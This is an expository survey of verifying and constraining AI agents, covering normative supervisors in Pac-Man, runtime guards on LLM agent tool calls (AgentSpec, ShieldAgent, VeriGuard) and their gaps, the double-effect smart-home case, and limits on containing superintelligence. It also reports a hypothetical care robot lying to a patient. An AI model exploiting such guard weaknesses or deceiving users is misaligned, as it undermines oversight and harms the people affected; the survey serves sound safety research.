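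In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues did this for the arcade game Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, it can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. The "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts.

Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions in the maze and the list of possible moves. It translates these into deontic logic, together with rules that define when a move counts as the prohibited act. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and within one square of where the player would land. A theorem prover then works out which moves are forbidden, the supervisor removes them, and the policy picks the best remaining move.

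Sometimes every move violates a norm, for instance when the player is trapped between two edible ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by subtracting the number of norms it violates from the number it complies with, and allows the moves with the highest score. Every norm counts equally in this score, unlike in the priority orders of Drechsler and Plump.

Neufeld and colleagues played 100 games with each version:

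| Version | Games won | Average score | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, policy trained to eat ghosts | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| All ghosts forbidden | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 |
| Only the blue ghost forbidden | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 |
| Blue ghost forbidden, dangerous places avoided | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 |

(The first row counts both ghosts, although no rule protected them in that version.)

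The average score fell after the ban on all ghosts mostly because the rule itself lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370. The player won slightly more often under the ban.

The supervisor saves a report of each violation, and these reports showed that the rare violations in the third version had two causes. Sometimes the blue ghost trapped the player in a corner. Other times, the player ate a special pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet edible when the supervisor checked the move, so the prohibition did not apply. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule to keep the player away from four dangerous places. The violations stopped, but the player won fewer games.

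### Learning from penalties

A filter examines one move at a time, so it can let the player reach a position where every move is forbidden. An agent trained on the rules can learn to avoid such positions. Neufeld therefore used the supervisor during training, where the theorem prover's conclusions determine when to punish the agent (*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, 2022). Neufeld later analysed and improved the supervisor's techniques in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (2024).

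In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted the restraining bolt, a method named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. They describe each possible violation in temporal logic and attach a penalty to it. These descriptions can include exceptions, deadlines and the duties that arise after a breach, such as those in Chisholm's story. Penalties work better than rewards here because an agent technically complies with a rule even when the rule does not apply, so it could collect more rewards for compliance by prolonging the game.

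*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applies these penalties to neural networks, again in Pac-Man but in a smaller maze. Without rules, the trained players ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With the vegan rule, players trained with two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, ate 0.009 and 0.005 per game respectively.

Somebody still has to set the size of the penalties. A strict ranking, in which the most important rule always comes first, can make an agent useless. If avoiding collisions outranks everything else, a self-driving car will stay in the garage whenever driving carries any chance of a collision. Neufeld and colleagues instead had a program try 100 combinations of penalties and pick the best using a formula that allows slightly more violations of an important rule in return for a large improvement elsewhere.

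Another test used two conflicting rules. One forbids eating ghosts, and the other requires the player to eat one before its score reaches 100. The best possible result is to eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in 3.6% of games. With the same rules and penalties, DQN missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. The written rules alone did not determine how well an agent behaved, so each trained agent needs its own tests.

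The method also assumes that the agent receives correct labels for what is happening, such as "ate the blue ghost". DQN still received these labels when it learned from images of the screen. But in a version that allowed it to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, it broke the rule about twice as often as when it learned from a list of game features. Edible ghosts turn pale, which makes the blue one hard to tell from the orange one.

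### Checking an AI agent's tool calls

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, for example to run code, send money or click on a web page. A program can intercept each call before it takes effect, as Arkin's governor did with a proposal to fire a weapon.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. One example concerns bank transfers:

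`trigger Transfer check !is_to_family_member enforce user_inspection`

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before sending money to anyone outside the family. Other responses stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or make the language model reconsider. Checking a condition takes a few milliseconds, while the agents in the study took about 10 to 25 seconds per task.

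Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first received 750 requests to write and run risky code, and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested fault. Wang and colleagues, acting as the user, let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. For code that could leak information through side effects such as timing, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

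The tests covered ten categories of hazard for an agent that handles household objects. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With 12 rules, it carried out none. One rule, which stops the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules also prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios.

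These results show that short rules can block known hazards with little overhead. But people wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks used in the tests, so the results are weaker evidence that such rules would block hazards nobody has described.

### Errors in translating rules

Writing every rule by hand is slow, and most organisations already have policies in plain language. Wang and colleagues therefore asked o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 96% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of its mistakes made a rule too narrow, and others made it too broad:

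| Requirement | What the generated rule did |
|---|---|
| Do not delete critical configuration files | Protected only files like those named in the examples |
| Do not heat unsuitable things on the stove | Missed a kettle filled with wine |
| Drive at no more than 30 km/h in fog or rain | Limited the speed only in the fast lane |
| Do not pour liquids where this is unsafe | Banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant |
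| Avoid collisions | Braked suddenly for any obstacle within five metres |

These rules are precise and consistent, so a checker that only compared them with one another would find nothing wrong. Most would also pass a test based on an obvious example. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but any translator still has to guess what people meant by a vague requirement such as "where this is unsafe".

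*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from policy documents, such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts policies from them and turns these into rules in temporal logic. It then splits complicated rules, rewrites vague ones and merges duplicates, and human experts may review the result. When an agent proposes an action, the system retrieves the rules for that kind of action. It uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition in those rules is true, and formally checks each rule.

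Because some extracted rules may be wrong, the system learns a weight for each one. It then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the action, and blocks the action if it worsens the fit too much. An action can therefore break a rule without being blocked. This reduces false alarms, but the final decision is a statistical judgment, though it uses the results of formal checks.

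On a collection of recorded web tasks, ShieldAgent judged about 91% of cases correctly and identified 90% of the rules that agents had broken. It wrongly raised an alarm in 4.8% of safe cases. Chen and colleagues also let it give feedback to a working web agent, and measured how often the agent's successful tasks complied with policy:

| Website or software | Agent alone | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
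| Online shop | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Content management system | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Reddit | 45.9% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| SuiteCRM, a customer database | 36.0% | 55.9% |

The improvement is large, especially on GitLab, a site for software projects, but about half of the successful tasks there still broke a policy. That is far more than one might expect from the 91% accuracy on recorded tasks. The table covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent failed because of the feedback.

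### Proving the policy code

A guard can be faulty too, so Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof about the code that does the checking. From a plain-language request and a description of the agent, a language model writes a policy function in Python. It also writes a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. The system then refines both in three stages:

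1. It looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
2. It generates test cases and corrects the code until they pass.
3. A program verifier, Nagini, tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. If this fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code or the contract.

The proof has the form {P} f {Q}, which means that if condition P is true when the function f starts, f will finish and condition Q will then be true. Unlike a test, it covers every input that satisfies P. But the second and third stages stop after a fixed number of attempts, so users need to check that the last attempt ended in a proof.

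One test set involves an assistant that answers questions about intensive-care patients from ten databases, and each type of user may see only some of the information. For a policy like this, the verifier could prove that the function refuses every forbidden combination of user and database. Such a proof is much stronger than a good result on sample questions, and the check while the agent runs is simple because the difficult work is done beforehand.

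But the function needs as input who is asking and which data the answer requires. In the experiments, a language model extracted this information from the agent's data during use. If the model misidentifies a restricted database as a permitted one, the function will correctly apply the policy to the wrong input and allow the request. The proof about the emergency-landing agent Ethan had the same weakness.

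The contract is another weak point because a language model derives it from the same request as the code. If the model misunderstands the request in the same way both times, the code fulfils the contract and the proof succeeds even though the code doesn't do what the user asked. The questions to the user in the first stage are the main protection against this, but the system can run without them.

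When the finished policy detects a violation, Miculicich and colleagues' system can end the whole task, block the one action, withhold the tool's result, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan. Ending the task is the most restrictive option, while asking for a new plan gives the agent a chance to finish its work in a permitted way.

### Coverage and pass rates

*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) compares proof before use, testing, and checking during use. Testing in chosen scenarios is inherently incomplete because people can hardly identify every critical one. Proof before use also has limits when an agent keeps learning or other agents can join the system, because nobody can predict everything the agent will encounter.

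Coverage-driven testing makes gaps in the tests easier to find and reduce. Testers list what the tests should exercise, such as every clause of every rule, record which items the tests have reached, and create new tests for the rest. Random testing can miss rare combinations. Suppose each condition in a nested rule is independently true in half of all random tests. The last clause of the exercise rule needs four conditions to be true, so it applies in one test out of 16 during training sessions. In a rule with 20 clauses, the longest kind in the speed tests of SLEEC@run.time, the last clause would apply about once in a million random tests, but a coverage-driven generator reaches it by setting all 20 conditions to true.

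Testers can cover physical situations in the same way. With Winfield's robots, for example, they could vary which human moves first, how far apart the humans are and how much time the robot has. This would show where the rescues fail, whereas an overall rate of 58% depends on how often each starting position occurred.

Testers cannot find a missing rule or a wrong expected answer just by covering all the written rules. A test that covered every clause of the exercise rule would still accept a robot that encourages an injured patient to continue. Testers have to get the expected answers from a source other than the rules, such as a nurse or ethicists. In the ethical Turing test, for example, they compare the machine's choices with those of ethicists.

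A system that passes every test can still fail later. One that fails in 0.1% of situations has a nearly even chance of passing 750 random tests in a row. In Pac-Man, the supervisor allowed no violations in 100 vegan games with the policy trained to eat ghosts, but the study also described a trap in which the player could not comply. Later tests of the supervisor, which Neufeld and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, recorded 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game. At a rate of 0.02, about one in seven series of 100 games would contain no violations.

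A proof removes this uncertainty for the cases in its model. Dennis and colleagues, for example, checked the consequence engine against every combination of predicted outcomes. Their check could not show how often a real robot would arrive too late, but the e-puck tests did. Tests and proofs therefore find different faults, and a good result from one does not replace the other.

Runtime checks can catch some of what both miss, because they examine the situation that actually occurs. But they also depend on a list of properties to check, and according to earlier work cited by Costantini, writing this list is the biggest obstacle to using runtime checks successfully.

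## Checking whether the rules express what people meant

An ethical reasoner can follow its moral principle exactly and still forbid what its designers want, because they did not realise what the principle implied. Dennis and Fisher describe a case that came up during work on a system named Juno. The designers of a smart home expected it to turn on the lights and evacuate residents if a fire broke out at night, because people need to see their way out. Its ethical reasoner forbade it from doing both.

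That principle was the principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad consequences. Juno's designers give actions and consequences a number, the utility, which is negative for anything bad. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad (its utility is at least 0).
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
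3. At least one intended consequence is good (its utility is above 0).
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

For condition 4, x is a means to y if both happen and y would not have happened without x. The reasoner tests this by switching x off in its model and recalculating whatever depends on it.

In the model, having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a utility of 10. People can see if it is daytime or the lights are on. They leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see, and during a fire they are safe only if they leave. At night, the house has four options:

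| Option | Result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay in danger | 0 |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 |

Only the last option has a positive total. But if the reasoner switches the lights off in its model, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. Having the lights on is therefore a bad consequence that serves as a means to a good one, so condition 4 forbids the evacuation. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing.

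### Moving the cost

The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to solve this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards giving "lights on" a utility of 0 and assigning the −1 to a separate consequence, using electricity. The total is still 9. If the reasoner removes the use of electricity from the model, the lights in the model stay on, although that could not happen in a real house. People can still see, so the cost is only a side effect, and condition 4 allows the evacuation.

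The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print also breaks two conditions they do not discuss. It lists having the lights on as an intended consequence, which breaks condition 2 until someone moves the cost. It breaks condition 3 because it lists people leaving as the intended consequence of an evacuation, but only people being safe has a positive utility. To fix this, someone would have to add safety to the intended consequences.

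Moving the cost doesn't change any facts about the house, and the same change could excuse things that the principle should forbid. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library of ethical reasoners that Juno builds on. In one of the paper's examples, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, exercises and becomes healthy. The example assigns a utility of −1 to his false belief and 5 to his health.

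Double effect forbids this lie because the false belief is a means to his health. But if a designer moved the −1 to a further consequence, such as "Mr Smith's trust is misplaced", the reasoner would permit the lie. Most people would probably accept electricity as a side effect of lighting but reject this description of lying. The two models have the same structure, though, and the five conditions give the same result for both.

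HERA can also apply other principles to the same model. Its utilitarian principle permits only the options with the highest total utility. Its Pareto principle permits an option unless some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none.

| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway trolley, which kills one person and saves five | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
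| Throw the biggest person off a sinking boat to save the other three | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

The verdict on the boat may surprise people who think of double effect as the stricter principle. In the model, the boat stays afloat because the person is no longer on board, not because he dies, so his death is not a means to anything. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot should hesitate and ask a person when its principles disagree. They don't try to pick the right principle.

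### Why approval is not enough

An attraction of explicit rules is that the people affected can read and approve them. Dennis and Fisher argue that a system built from approved rules still needs verification and can't be assumed "correct by construction". They point to the smart home, where every line of the model looked reasonable: lights use electricity, people need to see, and safety matters far more than a small cost. A resident could have approved all of it, especially in plain English, without noticing that it ruled out an evacuation at night. Even the expert designers had missed this.

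They divide the properties worth checking into two classes. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical option according to that theory. The proofs about the robot with Asimov's laws belong to this class. The second is whether the rules are the right ones, which people check by choosing scenarios and deciding in advance what the machine should do, as they did with the emergency landing.

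Even a perfect implementation of double effect would have left people in the burning house. The scenario reveals this fault in the rule because everyone can agree beforehand that the people should be evacuated.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, had already proved this property for two other versions of Juno, one utilitarian and one based on Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. They wrote it as

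□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

This means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The model checker tried every combination and sequence of contexts, such as day, night, noisy children and a parent watching television. This check covers far more situations than a person could review by hand, but someone had to think of fire before writing the property. The insufficiency check for SLEEC rules likewise depends on someone listing the possible harms first.

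Dennis and Fisher also suggest using scenarios after a machine goes into service. If it learns its users' values and stores them as explicit rules, it could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any preference that conflicts with ordinary ethics.

### Learning principles from cases

Designers can start with cases instead of writing a principle and then testing it on them. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that collects verdicts from ethicists and generates a principle that fits them. The ethicists name the features that matter in a case and score each possible action on them. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

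One set of cases asks whether a car should take control from its driver. Two of them produce these differences:

| Case | Better action | Staying in lane | Respect for the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave her in control | 0 | +2 |
| She drifts in and out of her lane with nothing ahead | Take control | +2 | −2 |

The program starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It raises the minimum difference required on each feature until the principle no longer allows a wrong verdict. If this also excludes a right verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. From these two cases it learns that an action is preferable if its difference is at least −1 on both features, or at least 1 on staying in lane.

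If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to identify another feature or score the cases more finely. This is useful even if nobody trusts the final principle, because it makes people say what they think the difference between the cases is.

After six cases, the principle has five clauses, and an action needs to satisfy only one of them to be preferable. It can do so by being better at keeping the car in its lane or by being better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could steer her back. Under the principle, steering her back is preferable because it keeps the car in its lane, but leaving her in control is also preferable because it protects the child. The principle fits all six verdicts but cannot settle this case, because in none of the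 six did staying in lane conflict with someone's safety.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. But many principles fit any finite set of verdicts. They note that another learning method, a decision tree, extracts a different rule from the same six cases.

### The ethical Turing test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated the learned principles with an ethical Turing test, which measures how often a machine and an ethicist prefer the same action in a dilemma. In Alan Turing's original test, people try to distinguish a machine's conversation from a human's.

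The test had 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, responding to patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question.

The result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and the lowest individual score was 75%.

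On six questions, the reported majority also depends on the project's ethicist, because the four outside ethicists were evenly split. The 17 answers that differed from the program's were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions must have had two differing answers.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, and that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in such a sensitive area. That was reasonable in 2014, but a person refusing help or medicine is now a standard example in research on care robots.

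They also expect agreement to rise if the questions highlight the relevant features more clearly. It probably would, but the test would then be less independent, because the questions would direct the judges towards the features the program already uses.

The choice of those features is itself a problem, because GenEth describes an action only by its scores on them. It cannot represent the difference between a means and a side effect unless somebody adds a feature for it. An ethicist who believes in double effect would need that feature, but a utilitarian would not. The choice therefore favours some moral theories before anyone gives the program a verdict, as Charisi and colleagues warned about learning in general. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* adds that what makes an ethical feature suitable is not well understood. For example, a later version of GenEth for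 robots included "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, as a feature alongside "good".

More recent variants of the test ask the public to rate moral advice. The Decoder reports a study by Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes a newspaper column on ethics. Participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a similar survey, in which 286 American adults judged ten pairs of answers from people and from GPT-4. These studies show that readers like the models' answers, but they do not produce a principle that anyone could inspect or verify. A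 well-written answer can also earn a high rating even if it is wrong.

### Asking the people affected

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents, their relatives and caregivers, rather than ethicists, want from a care robot. All three groups put residents' autonomy above care. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". But when asked whether a resident could walk back to her room alone, a caregiver answered that this depends on the situation and that safety can come first, because staff might not be able to find her afterwards.

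The groups agree on how to rank autonomy against care, but a designer who wants a fixed priority order cannot use that ranking to decide what to do when autonomy conflicts with safety. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers rejected one-size-fits-all approaches and said that a robot's suitability depends on the patient, the task and the setting. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, found that decision-makers do not know whose interests to consider, or how.

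Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose a procedure for conflicts of this kind. In their example, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot, so respect for her autonomy conflicts with preventing harm. They draw the decision as a ladder. On the way up, the robot notices the refusal and checks how important and urgent the medicine is. At the top, people decide which value should come first. On the way down, the robot carries out their decision. Townsend and colleagues ask these people to choose as if they did not know whether they would be the patient, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.

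In the example, preventing harm comes first if the medicine is critical, such as insulin. If it is a vitamin, autonomy comes first, but the robot counts refusals and calls for support after ten. Townsend and colleagues set these priorities themselves to illustrate the method, without involving patients or nurses, and leave interviews to later work. A doctor or lawyer would probably ask whether the patient is capable of making the decision, which the rule for critical medicine does not cover.

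The example also shows how meaning can change between an English sentence and a formal rule. For critical medicine, the two versions differ:

| Urgency | English sentence | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give the medicine and call support immediately | Do both within one minute |
| Medium | Wait two hours, then do both | Do both within one minute |
| Low | Wait two hours, then do both | Do both at any time within two hours |

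The formal exception applies when `urgency<medium`, which leaves out medium urgency. It also changes a two-hour wait into a two-hour deadline. Someone who approved the English sentence would not have approved the rule the robot follows. Either version could be the intended one, and a consistency checker would accept both.

In a study of 396 members of the public, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues tested a method for resolving conflicts between commitments on social media, such as one to share somebody's location and another not to. Their model chooses the commitment that best supports the user's values, such as privacy or safety. Data on these values significantly improved its predictions of what the user would prefer, as did data on which commitment was more recent and what type of norm was involved. This suggests that a system could settle some conflicts separately for each user. This approach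 would be less helpful when one person's choice affects others, as when a resident walks off alone and the staff have to look for her.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a system for handling conflicts between people that represents the moral views of the manufacturer, society and the users. It finds an agreement among these groups through formal argumentation, a method for working out which arguments survive objections, but the result still depends on who supplies the arguments.

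Calinescu and colleagues accept that a group may never agree. They say the group needs ways to negotiate a ranking of values and a criterion for when to stop. If the people involved cannot settle on requirements, the developers should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

### Proofs and declared values

A proof about an ethical reasoner shows that a machine with the declared values V has some property. Someone who rejects V can accept every step of the proof and still object to the machine. For example, one correct proof could show that a care robot always lets residents walk back to their rooms alone, and another could show that a different robot always stops them.

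Designers can reduce the problem by looking for properties that hold under several sets of values. The two versions of Juno both evacuate in a fire, so a utilitarian and a Kantian could each accept that result. The versions differ over when to turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian version does so whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents, but the Kantian version does so only for the presents. The children benefit from the presents, whereas quieting them so the parent can watch television would treat them merely as a means to the parent's pleasure.

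Even the agreement about fire is less independent than it seems, because the Kantian principle can only veto actions, and Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions it allowed. With the Kantian principle alone, the house would have been as likely to evacuate on a quiet evening as to turn on the lights.

Dennis and colleagues end their paper by asking whose ethics such a system captures and who is not consulted. In the smart home example, the model includes the parent's wish to watch television but gives the children no say, even though the console is meant to keep them quiet.

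## What formal verification cannot show

People who agree on values can still expect too much from a proof. Critics have argued that some guarantees about machines are impossible in principle, and that others don't extend to the physical world. Some of these arguments have good replies.

### No checker can judge every program

Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether the program will ever perform a forbidden act, such as firing a weapon. This leads to a contradiction:

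1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and performs the forbidden act once T has finished.
3. The new program performs the forbidden act if and only if T finishes on I.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore also settles whether T finishes on I.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no checker can correctly judge the behavior of every program.

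Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give this proof for harming humans and conclude that nobody can build a control system that runs a superintelligent machine's program if and only if the program will harm no one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more direct route to the contradiction, in which a program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

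Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) show in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that considering only programs that always finish does not avoid the problem. In their thought experiment, a villain who claims to have reformed delivers the software for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is sound and detain her if it could ever send a trolley into a group of workers. The robot has the full source code, and she truthfully promises that the software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of its input.

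Let B be any program and y any input for it. A programmer could write software that receives a signal of n bits and simulates B on y for n steps. If B finishes in that time, the software switches the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it stops without acting. This software always finishes quickly, but a dangerous signal exists exactly when B finishes on y. A robot that could always tell whether such software has a dangerous signal could therefore solve the halting problem.

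This also limits the remedy named in the title of Melo and colleagues' paper, machines that always halt. Such machines can still be impossible to check if their inputs have no maximum length. Limiting the input helps, because a neural network that reads L bits has only 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues warn in their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that this guarantee disappears when an agent runs such a network in an open-ended loop. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, which also limits how much input it can receive.

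### Refusing whatever has no proof

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that may answer "not proved". Such a checker can avoid approving any unsafe program if it is allowed to refuse some safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of control excludes this option because it requires the system to run every harmless program. They correctly say that the best anyone can achieve is a small but positive error rate, but all the errors can be refusals of safe programs.

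Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that the law require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though finding one may be impossible. The robot at the railway could refuse to install any software that came without a proof. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government could excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as provably unavoidable, and requiring proofs would weaken that excuse.

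*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021) argues that engineers need to verify the particular program they have written, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligence so restricted would be useless, because it would have to be able to run any program to help with epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

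Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption looks more realistic now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run code that nobody has seen before. Designers can still demand a proof for each new program, or run it in isolation with a time limit. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs they would have to refuse, which remains an open question. Englert and colleagues point out that even defining a "typical" program is difficult, because what counts as typical depends on how one encodes programs.

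### How states multiply

The halting problem concerns computers with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so in principle a checker could examine them all. But real machines have too many states for this to be practical. A single megabit of memory gives 2^1,000,000 states, while Melo and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about 2^80.

Each yes-or-no condition in a model doubles the number of possible states, so thirty conditions give 1,073,741,824 states. A checker that examined a million states per second would need 18 minutes for thirty conditions and more than 36,000 years for sixty. Researchers call this the state explosion problem. The problem affected the governor with Asimov's laws when a third task raised the number of rankings from 27 to 19,683.

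Abstraction reduces the number of states by ignoring differences that are irrelevant to the requirement. Suppose a model of a robot records its battery charge in whole percentages and its distance from a person in whole centimetres, up to ten metres. The model has 101 × 1,001 = 101,101 states. If the rules depend only on whether the battery is low and whether the person is within half a metre, four states are enough.

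A proof about the smaller model applies to the real robot only if the smaller model allows everything the robot can do. If the robot moves ten centimetres at a time, a step from three metres away leaves it far from the person, while a step from 51 centimetres brings it near. The smaller model records both starting positions as "far", so it has to allow both outcomes whenever the robot steps from "far". If none of the smaller model's runs breaks a rule, no run of the detailed model does either. But the smaller model also includes impossible runs, such as one in which the robot crosses the room in a single step. A counterexample may therefore be a false alarm, in which case engineers have to divide "far" into smaller ranges and check again.

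Compositional proof splits the system into parts. Two separate components with 15 true-or-false conditions each have 2 × 32,768 = 65,536 states to check, instead of about a billion when they are checked together. Each proof usually relies on an assumption about the other component. The proof about an ethical reasoner might assume that the planner always offers at least one plan, and somebody then has to prove this about the planner. The method saves less when the components share many conditions.

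A checker can also handle many states at once by describing them with a formula. In a model with 30 true-or-false conditions, the formula "the smoke alarm is on" covers more than 500 million states. Model checkers have used such techniques since around 1990 to handle some systems with more than 10^20 states. A large number of states therefore doesn't rule out verification if the system has a regular structure that the checker can exploit.

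### Proofs about models and machines

A proof about a model, even a very large model, does not show that the physical machine behaves the same way. The philosopher James Fetzer based a general objection on this in *Program verification* (1988). People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Whether that process matches its logical description is an empirical question that no amount of observation can settle for good. Fetzer concluded that a generally applicable and "completely reliable" method of guaranteeing what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

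The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that physics has the same limitation. Newton's laws describe a simplified model, yet they are accurate enough to land people on the moon. In his view, Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

Paulson's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have proved that all its functions are correct. They still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, performance, timing, and how the core works with other software. They also validate the interface by testing whether it does what they intended. Paulson adds that researchers found bugs in CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, but only in the unverified parts.

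Fetzer's and Paulson's positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. Fetzer denied that verification could be completely reliable, and Paulson does not claim that it is. The blogger egdaylight, who takes Fetzer's side, complains that researchers say "program" when they mean a representation of one. The complaint is fair. For instance, the proof about Winfield's consequence engine covered a Java program that was not on his robots. Researchers should therefore state what a proof covers, but they need not give up proofs.

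A proof's practical value depends on how well people can test its assumptions. Engineers can test a processor against its manual millions of times, but ethical rules often depend on assumptions that are much harder to test.

### Detecting manipulation

In another of Englert and colleagues' scenarios, you see the villain pulling the lever that would send a trolley into the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting. Rust has jammed the switch, so the shot would injure her for nothing, but you do not know this. If a robot faced this choice and shot her, a proof that it always picks the least harmful option according to its information would still hold. In this case, at least, an engineer could fit a sensor to detect the jam.

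No sensor detects whether a message manipulates the user. Drechsler and Plump's rule against manipulation bans "willfully distorting another person's judgment". To apply it, a detector has to determine what the speaker is trying to do, what the listener would otherwise have thought, and whether the influence was fair. The verified program receives only the detector's yes-or-no answer.

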